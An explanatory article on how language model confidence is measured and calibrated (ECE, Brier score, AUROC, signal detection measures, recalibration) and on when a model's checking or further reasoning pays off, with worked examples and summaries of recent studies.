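# Calibration of language model confidence and decisions to verify or deliberate

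## What confidence and checking mean for a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For that, its confidence must tend to be higher on right answers, which researchers call discrimination. Confidence can also lead a model to decline to answer, check its answer or reason for longer instead of answering at once, though it may not do so on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

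Statisticians have studied calibration for decades, but the companies that build language models rarely publish figures on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each report gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

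### From a question to an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, responds to the question "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" when instructed to answer in one word. The model receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The sequence goes through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer turns one set of numbers, the activations, into another. Some layers work on each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. It ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and in this example "Basketball" is the most likely. The software then picks a token (the most likely one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities),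 adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the answer is complete.

A language model can perform several steps of inference in a single forward pass. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

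On the Jordan question, the researchers also found a group of internal features that promotes refusal. These "can't answer" features are active by default in a conversation, but "known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress them. Jordan's name activates the "known answer" features but Michael Batkin's does not, and Haiku's response to the same question about Batkin was an apology that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model and gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the researchers tested the account on the original model. When they strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess.

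### Four signals of confidence

An observer can measure a model's confidence in the answer "Basketball" in several ways. Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer in its forward pass, such as 0.97 for "Basketball". For a longer answer, one multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. Because the product shrinks as answers grow, researchers often take its nth root, where n is the number of tokens, which here gives 0.87. The result measures how probable the wording was, so probability is split between "Basketball" and "He played basketball" even though both are right. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, so *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reads token confidence from the probabilities of the option letters.

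Verbal confidence is what the model states, in words or on a scale from 0 to 100, when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this statement as text, through further forward passes, so it may not match the probability the model gave its original answer. The stated numbers can also vary too little to be of much use. On one of Kumaran's tests, the model Gemma 4 31B replied "100" more than 98% of the time.

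Sampling agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly in separate conversations, with random sampling turned on. If 19 of 20 answers are "basketball", agreement is 95%. With free-form answers, a person or program must first decide which ones mean the same thing. If the model makes the same error every time, agreement is still 100%.

Reading the remaining signal requires access to the model's internals. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from many questions with known answers, to predict from the activations alone whether an answer is right. They can then apply it to the Jordan question. Kumaran trained a probe on activations from the position just after the model's answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that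 the activations carry information about correctness, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

A person using a chat window sees only the generated text, including any verbal confidence and hedging. They can also measure sampling agreement by asking the same question again. Outsiders can get token probabilities only through the APIs that companies offer to software developers, and several newer models don't provide them there. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." GPT-5.1 still returned some. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, reports that those two models returned none, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had. Probes need the model's weights, so only its developer can use them unless the weights are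 publicly available. Kumaran points out that verbal confidence is the only measure left for many widely used models.

### What a model can do besides answering at once

Haiku's apology over Michael Batkin is an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer. It could also have verified a draft answer by rereading it, working it out afresh or asking whether it was correct. It could have reasoned further before answering, or thrown an answer away and tried again. Models that work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks, have more options, including switching strategy and asking for help (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

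For a language model, reasoning further means writing more tokens. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation one forward pass can do. Writing intermediate text lets the model do more, because each later pass can use the earlier text through the attention layers. Developers have trained "reasoning models" to write such text before the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. These reasoning tokens take up room in the context window, the stretch of text the model can read at one time. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and offers a summary.

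The guide includes one such summary, for the question "What is the capital of France?" In it, the model treats the answer as a well-known fact and then considers whether the reply should have a hint of Parisian charm, but the summary shows no check of the answer. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor indicator of whether it verified its answer, at least on easy questions.

The model also doesn't decide alone how long to deliberate. The developer sets a level of effort, and within that level the model uses fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Some models always reason. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept the effort setting "none", while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Retries often come from a separate program that reruns the model under some rule. So when a system checks its answer, this shows that the model acted on its own confidence only if the decision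 to check came from the model's output.

### Monitoring and control

Much of this research now takes its vocabulary from *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990). They divided thinking into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops some activity. They compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end of the line, so a system needs both to steer itself. Either can exist alone, as when a spy has information about a system but no power over it, or when a mechanism acts without any feedback.

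A student revising for an exam follows this loop by studying an item, judging how well they have learned it, and moving on once that judgement reaches the level needed. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they recalled 49% on the later test. They may have overestimated how well they had learned the items, or they may have stopped studying before they felt sure. We cannot tell which from when they stopped. Similarly, when a language model gives a wrong answer without checking it, we cannot tell from that alone whether the model was overconfident or answered despite low confidence.

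Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, much as a student of optics studies a telescope to find where it distorts instead of simply trusting it. Researchers can treat a model's "90% sure" the same way, without first deciding whether any feeling lies behind it, such as the feeling of rightness that psychologists study in people.

Researchers have applied the concept of metacognition, the umbrella term for monitoring and control, loosely to language models. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) found no agreed definition and noted that many papers use the term for any model that reflects on its output and revises it. Experiments can still test separately whether a confidence signal tracks correctness and whether the model's choice to answer, abstain or check follows that signal.

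A model's choices alone don't show whether it lacks a usable confidence signal or has one and doesn't act on it. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each answer they had just given. Eight withdrew wrong answers at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than right ones. Five kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong, and one, DeepSeek R1, withdrew more than 90% even though nearly all were right. Cacioli considers the behavior of the five consistent with monitoring without control, where a model has a signal but doesn't act on it. But a model with no usable signal would behave the same way, so researchers also need to measure the signal.

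Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured both confidence and effort in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. Nine models rated their chances before solving a problem and again afterwards. (The later rating is called a "judgment of learning", a term Nelson and Narens used for a forecast of future recall.) Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, though how closely varied from model to model. The length of the models' reasoning, a measure of effort, did not consistently rise or fall with the ratings.

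Cao and colleagues then used a small program outside the model to decide, from the model's ratings, when to try a question again. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because its ratings were the most reliable of the nine. Over 1,859 questions, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and having a model combine them reached only 53.7%. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the ratings. In a comparison on 100 questions, the full method scored 47.0% and retrying at random with the same budget scored 45.7%, a difference well within chance.

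Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty for a wrong answer to as much as 100 points, while a right answer earned one point and an abstention earned none. At the highest penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the model is right about 99 times in 100. The models still answered almost every question, even when explicitly told to use their confidence to decide. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, all ten models compared would have lost fewer points if they had chosen whether to answer based on their stated confidence. But that confidence differed from their actual accuracy on the test by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, and a model that abstained from every question would have scored zero, better than any of the ten would have scored even by following its stated confidence.

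Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite failure, in which the choice follows a signal but the signal is wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. They were apparently active because Karpathy's name was familiar, which did not mean the model knew his papers. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer, so its choice did depend on them.

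That result comes from one prompt in one model, but Kumaran's results with eight models point to the same conclusion. The models answered questions and stated their confidence, then later decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". On average, their stated confidence predicted that decision clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This is compatible with the persistent answering that Wang and colleagues observed, because a model can withhold the answers it is least confident about and still fail to withhold more of them when mistakes matter more.

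Both questions matter to someone who relies on the answer, because that person usually sees only a sentence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound sure and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. They cite evaluations in which models invented court decisions with complete confidence. If the confidence signal does not track correctness, it misdirects the reader's checking. If it does track correctness but changes neither the wording nor the decision to answer, the reader cannot tell a shaky answer from a solid one. Liu and colleagues describe a clinical system faced with conflicting evidence, which ought to detect the conflict, say that it does not know, and pass the case to a clinician.

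## How calibration is measured, and when a check is worth its cost

The usual measures of calibration use, for each answer, a confidence p between 0 and 1 and a mark y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those are right. The model is overconfident in both groups, because its accuracy is only 75% in the first and 50% in the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these accuracies would hold over many more questions.

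Grading errors can also distort measured calibration. When right answers are marked wrong, a model looks more overconfident than it is. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, scored answers to trivia questions by matching them against lists of accepted answers. In a spot check, human graders found a missed-match rate of 30.1%, mostly because the lists lacked a valid variant of the answer.

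### Four measures worked by hand

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins each 0.1 wide, and draw one point per bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Both points in the example lie below the diagonal, one at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.75, the other at confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.50. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents.

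Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − qₖ|

Here bin k holds nₖ of the N answers, with accuracy aₖ and average confidence qₖ. For the 100 answers, ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

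Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 0.9 confidence, each of the 45 right answers adds 0.01 and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 23.0, so the Brier score is 0.230.

If an answer has probability q of being correct, the expected Brier score for stating confidence p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a model gets its lowest expected score, which is the best one, by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because many different sets of confidence values can give an ECE of zero.

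AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example's 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones make 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 pairs (45 × 20), and the two are tied in 1,075. AUROC is therefore (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63.

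### Calibrated but useless

Suppose someone corrects the model's overconfidence by replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.50. Both points move onto the diagonal and ECE falls to zero. AUROC stays at 0.63 because the ranking of answers by confidence doesn't change. Giving all 100 answers the model's overall accuracy, 0.65, as their confidence also brings ECE to zero, but AUROC drops to 0.5.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
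|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

A person who has time to check only 40 answers can check the 40 with the lowest confidence, which contain 20 of the 35 errors. If every answer has a confidence of 0.65, the person can only pick at random, and 40 random answers contain 14 errors on average.

The Brier score gives the constant 0.65 a slightly better result than the original confidences, although only the originals help to find errors. This happens because the score combines three quantities:

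Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and here it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The original confidences have a reliability of 0.0175 and a resolution of 0.015, so miscalibration raises the Brier score slightly more than resolution lowers it. Recalibration removes the reliability term and leaves resolution unchanged.

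Real models show the same split. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared verbal confidence with sampling agreement on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. Verbal confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and recalibrated verbal confidence mostly stayed near that figure. Someone choosing by ECE alone would have picked verbal confidence, even though it was worse at finding errors.

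Training can produce the same pattern. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run with rewards for calibrated confidence in which ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

### Recalibrating, and what it does to the ranking

To recalibrate a model, researchers compare its confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers, then fit a function that converts confidence into expected accuracy. They apply this function to the model's confidence on new questions. This works only as far as the new questions resemble the old ones.

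Isotonic regression fits a step function that never goes down as confidence rises, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error. On the 100 answers, it maps 0.9 to exactly 0.75 and 0.6 to exactly 0.50. It cannot reverse the order of two answers, but it can give them the same value. It would have done so here if the answers at 0.9 had been less accurate than those at 0.6.

Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, T. A model computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by T first:

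probability of option j = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which reduces overconfidence. When there are two options, setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds. Confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. Confidence of 0.6 becomes about 0.55, but the accuracy for that group is 0.50, so an ECE of 0.02 remains. No single T can correct both groups, because any T that brought 0.6 down to 0.50 would also bring 0.9 down to 0.50.

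Despite this limit, the method often works well. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a network that sorted images into 100 categories. The method reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%.

Dividing all the scores for one question by the same T cannot change which option is highest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Researchers often say that the ranking of questions by confidence also stays the same. For example, *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) states that temperature scaling does not modify the ranking of inputs. This is true when there are two options, because a larger gap between their scores always means higher confidence, whatever the T. It is also true when the confidence is the probability of "yes" to "Is this answer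 correct?"

When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change the order in which answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to one of five options and 0.10 to each of the others, while on a two-option question it gives 0.55 to one and 0.45 to the other. The five-option answer has the higher confidence. At a temperature (T) of 2, its confidence falls to 0.38 because the four weaker options all gain probability, while the confidence of the two-option answer falls only to 0.53. The two-option answer now ranks higher, so AUROC can change even though the model's answers stay the same.

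However, better calibration does not usually improve ranking. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin lowered AUROC, because answers with slightly different confidences now shared a value. Ranking answers better requires a score that uses more information than the original confidence. For this reason, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends scores that can use features of the input.

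Sampling temperature uses the same division by T, but applies it while the model is writing, so it changes which tokens the software draws and therefore the answers themselves. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the accuracy of the Llama-3 base model on trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. AUROC rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, so a higher AUROC doesn't mean that a model is more accurate. It rose because the confidences of right and wrong answers moved further apart.

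### How the bins change ECE

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose the model had instead given 0.65 to the 60 answers that were 75% accurate, and 0.75 to the 40 that were 50% accurate. With bins 0.1 wide, the two groups fall into separate bins with gaps of 0.10 and 0.25, so ECE is 0.16. With bins 0.2 wide, they share one bin with an average confidence of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.65, so ECE is 0.04. ECE is lower with the wider bin because the model is underconfident in one group and overconfident in the other, and these errors partly cancel when the groups are averaged together.

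Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone produces a gap when a bin holds few answers. If the 100 recalibrated answers had slightly different confidences and each fell into its own bin, ECE would be about 0.43 even for a perfectly calibrated model. With only the two groups, it would still be about 0.05 on a typical set of 100 answers. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) sets out formally that with unlimited data, binning can only hide miscalibration, but with a limited sample, finer bins add noise.

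*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the number of answers, so that eight times as many answers would justify only twice as many bins. Sample size matters at least as much as the number of bins. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), researchers need at least 500 answers to reliably detect a calibration error of 10% and 10,000 to detect one of 2%, even with versions of ECE designed to reduce its bias.

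Choices such as the number of bins can change the result of a comparison. Ghosh and colleagues compared a probe with verbal confidence on the same questions. Verbal confidence looked clearly better calibrated with 15 bins (an ECE of 0.037, against 0.050 for the probe), but the two were nearly equal with 10 bins (0.033 and 0.034).

Many researchers prefer bins that hold equal numbers of answers, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes as less biased than bins of equal width. But if a model outputs "100" almost every time, as Gemma 4 31B did on one of Kumaran's tests, no choice of boundaries can separate those answers. Sometimes the prompt fixes the bins. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), so it can't distinguish a confidence of 0.91 from one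 of 0.99. The prompt's wording can also change the confidence itself, which is a separate problem.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Sometimes a model only labels its answer right or wrong, without giving a numerical confidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates two factors in these judgments. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the model requires before it labels an answer right.

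For judgments about one's own answers, a hit is calling a right answer right, and a false alarm is calling a wrong answer right. If H is the share of right answers that the model calls right, and F the share of wrong answers that it calls right, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A negative c means that it leans towards "right".

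Suppose the model in the example says "right" whenever its confidence is 0.9 and "wrong" whenever it is 0.6. Then H is 45/65, or 0.69, and F is 15/35, or 0.43. This gives a d′ of 0.68 and a c of −0.16, which means weak sensitivity and a slight bias towards saying "right". Recalibrating the two confidence levels to 0.75 and 0.50 doesn't change d′ or c, as long as the threshold for saying "right" still falls between them.

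Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, show why simple agreement is a poor substitute. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its performance on 90.7% of questions, the highest agreement among the three commercial models tested. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have had higher agreement if it had claimed to know every answer. Its d′ was 0.68, the lowest of the three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest agreement, 81.9%, and the highest d′, 0.95.

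The published rates show that the two models differ in their criterion. Gemini claimed to know 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a criterion of about −1.5. Claude claimed to know 84% and 53% respectively, which gives a criterion of about −0.5.

A model can have reasonable sensitivity and still miss most of its errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked whether they were correct. It endorsed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.67 and a criterion (c) of −1.34. A stricter criterion would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers, even if the model got no better at telling the two apart.

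The right remedy therefore depends on whether the problem is the model's sensitivity or its criterion. In a test of deciding when to call an outside tool, reported in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Dong and colleagues also warn that a criterion estimated this way depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so one can't compare criteria across benchmarks.

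The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width. Cacioli found unequal widths in every condition and used a corrected version of d′, which was higher for Mistral 7B (1.97) than for Llama-3 8B (1.39). But Mistral had the lower AUROC (0.713 against 0.773), and binning the data differently lowered its corrected d′ to around 1.5. When d′ and AUROC disagree, AUROC is the safer guide to ranking because it assumes nothing about the shape of the curves.

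Psychologists also use meta-d′, which compares how well people judge their answers with how well they do the task. It requires a task with two possible responses, such as saying which of two stimuli appeared. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) argues that meta-d′ does not suit open-ended questions because researchers would have to use correctness as both the task and the thing judged. The ratio of the two scores would then be close to 1 for any model.

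### What a good score leaves open

A confidence score may have a high AUROC because it reflects how hard each question is, without evaluating the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated score that depends only on question difficulty and had perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score is useful for deciding which questions to send to an expert, but it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

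Ghosh and colleagues found a similar problem in real models. They trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether its repeated answers to a question would disagree. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe on factual questions in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, measured at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared. To rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting only the question's wording, researchers can compare several answers to the same question or include a baseline that sees only the question.

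None of these measures shows whether the model uses the confidence signal. A model that rechecks every answer in which its confidence is 0.6 can have the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC as one that rechecks answers at random. Researchers have to observe what the models do to tell them apart. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did so by offering models contracts to accept or decline, and found that they mostly accepted when their stated chance of success was above some threshold. This doesn't prove that confidence caused the choice, since both could depend on something else, such as how familiar the task looked. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the signal inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku.

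### When a check pays

Whether a model should check an answer depends on more than the model's confidence. Let p be the probability that the answer is right and L the loss from an error. From here on, c is the cost of a check, not a criterion. A check corrects a wrong answer with probability r and makes a right answer wrong with probability f.

Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With a check, the answer ends up wrong if it was wrong and the check failed to repair it, or if it was right and the check spoiled it. The expected loss is then (1 − p)(1 − r)L + pfL + c. The check is worthwhile if it lowers the total, which happens when

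(1 − p)rL − pfL > c

Solving for p gives the threshold (rL − c) / ((r + f)L), below which a check is worthwhile. With L = 1, r = 0.4, f = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.35 / 0.42, or about 0.83.

In the example, a model that follows its stated confidence checks the 40 answers at 0.6 but not the 60 at 0.9. If 0.9 were the true accuracy, a check would reduce the expected loss by only 0.022 per answer, less than its cost of 0.05. But the true accuracy of that group is 0.75, so a check reduces the expected loss by 0.085, and the model should have checked those answers too. Its expected total loss is 29.4, compared with 27.3 if it had checked all 100, so its overconfidence adds 2.1 to the loss.

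Raising the cost of a check to 0.10 lowers the threshold to about 0.71, so only the 40 less accurate answers warrant a check.

| Confidence given | Total loss, check costs 0.05 | Total loss, check costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 29.4 (checks 40) | 31.4 (checks 40) |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 27.3 (checks 100) | 31.4 (checks 40) |
| 0.65 for every answer | 27.3 (checks 100) | 32.3 (checks 100) |

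At the lower price, the constant 0.65 leads to a better decision than the overconfident numbers, because it means checking every answer, which happens to be right. At the higher price it leads to a worse decision, because it is the same for every answer and so doesn't show which ones are worth checking. Only the confidence that is both calibrated and informative leads to the best decision at both prices.

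*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) traces the idea behind the rule to the computer scientists Russell and Wefald, who argued in 1991 that a computation is valuable only to the extent that its expected contribution to later decisions justifies the time and resources it takes. The same reasoning applies to both checks and further deliberation.

The rule has one threshold if the model must give an answer, and two if it can also discard the answer. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider a score that is easy to obtain and a check that takes more resources but always finds the truth, such as inspection by an expert. They prove that if the score is calibrated, the best policy is to discard answers below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper one and check those in between. If accepting an error and discarding a right answer each carry a penalty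 of 1, and checking carries a penalty of 0.05, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. The policy therefore saves many checks only if the score is often close to 0 or 1. Similar reasoning applies to experiments in which abstaining earns points.

### Estimating repairs and damage

The threshold is sensitive to r and f. If a check repaired only 10% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the threshold in the example would drop from 0.83 to 0.42, and neither group would be worth checking. Models can also lower their accuracy by reviewing their own work. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, reports that when five models without extended reasoning reviewed their answers, they spoiled 342 and improved 233. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. The rule predicts a larger drop on easy questions, because they offer more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones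 to repair. When checking lowers accuracy overall, checking every answer would be a mistake even if it took no time or compute.

When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to review its trivia answers and try again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Reviewing every answer is therefore worthwhile if the resources a review uses are worth less than 3.7% of the loss from an error. But the repair rate varied widely. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged wrong, but only 27% of those it had judged correct. Self-review is therefore least likely to help with confident errors, and the simple rule with a fixed repair rate r overstates the value of checking them.

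How to respond to doubt also depends on its source. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question and uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. They suggest abstaining in the first case and looking the fact up, or training the model further, in the second. Both kinds of uncertainty should lower p, but rereading the answer doesn't remove either.

Measured repair rates can also be artefacts of grading. Benchmarks usually use a program to find the final answer in the model's text, and count the answer as wrong if the program finds none. If a model runs out of space before stating its answer and then states it during the review, this counts as a repair even though the reasoning has not changed. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated such cases from real changes of answer. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable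 answers were common, these answers accounted for more of the change in accuracy than real revisions did. In a smaller test of two much larger models, apparent gains reached 27.5 percentage points, but real revisions contributed nothing to any of them. A rule based on these apparent gains would trigger many checks when asking the model to restate its answer would have been enough.

A model can also check more than once. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy after a review into the right answers that the model keeps and the wrong ones that it fixes. In the notation used here, an accuracy of A before the review becomes A(1 − f) + (1 − A)r afterwards. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same split to repeated rounds. With r at 0.4 and f at 0.02, three rounds raise the example's accuracy from 65% to 77.7%, 85.1% and then 89.3%, and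 it can never pass 95.2%. The third round adds only 4.3 points, so at a cost of 0.05 per check it is not worth running on every answer.

Errors that survive one check are probably harder to repair than new ones, but that calculation assumes they are equally easy. In *MatSciBench*, 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong were unchanged. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) avoids the assumption by comparing the results of stopping and continuing from the same point, and counting the cost of continuing.

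## Tests of stated and token-based confidence against correct answers

The usual way to test a model's confidence is to give it questions with known answers, record its confidence in each answer, and mark each one right or wrong. This shows whether confidence and correctness go together on those questions, but not what produces the confidence or whether the relation holds on other questions. It also requires answers that someone can mark. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that an open-ended request can have many valid answers, so researchers have no single wording whose probability they could measure and no agreed way to judge a response right or wrong. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from trivia, exam questions and short problems, not from essays or advice.

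### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These were mostly base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the answer letters closely matched how often those letters were right, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

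Changing the question format by replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. A model can compare four concrete options without being able to determine whether any one of them is right.

For questions without multiple-choice options, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. They call the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was usually near 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped further on short answers, but less on long ones.

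Companies turn base models into assistants through post-training. This often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of responses that people would rate highly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, and calibration was worse afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had also found worse calibration in a brief test of models trained with RLHF. They largely corrected it on three evaluations by dividing the models' scores by a temperature of 2.5, so RLHF had mostly made those models' probabilities too extreme.

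Post-trained models still differed widely in calibration. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

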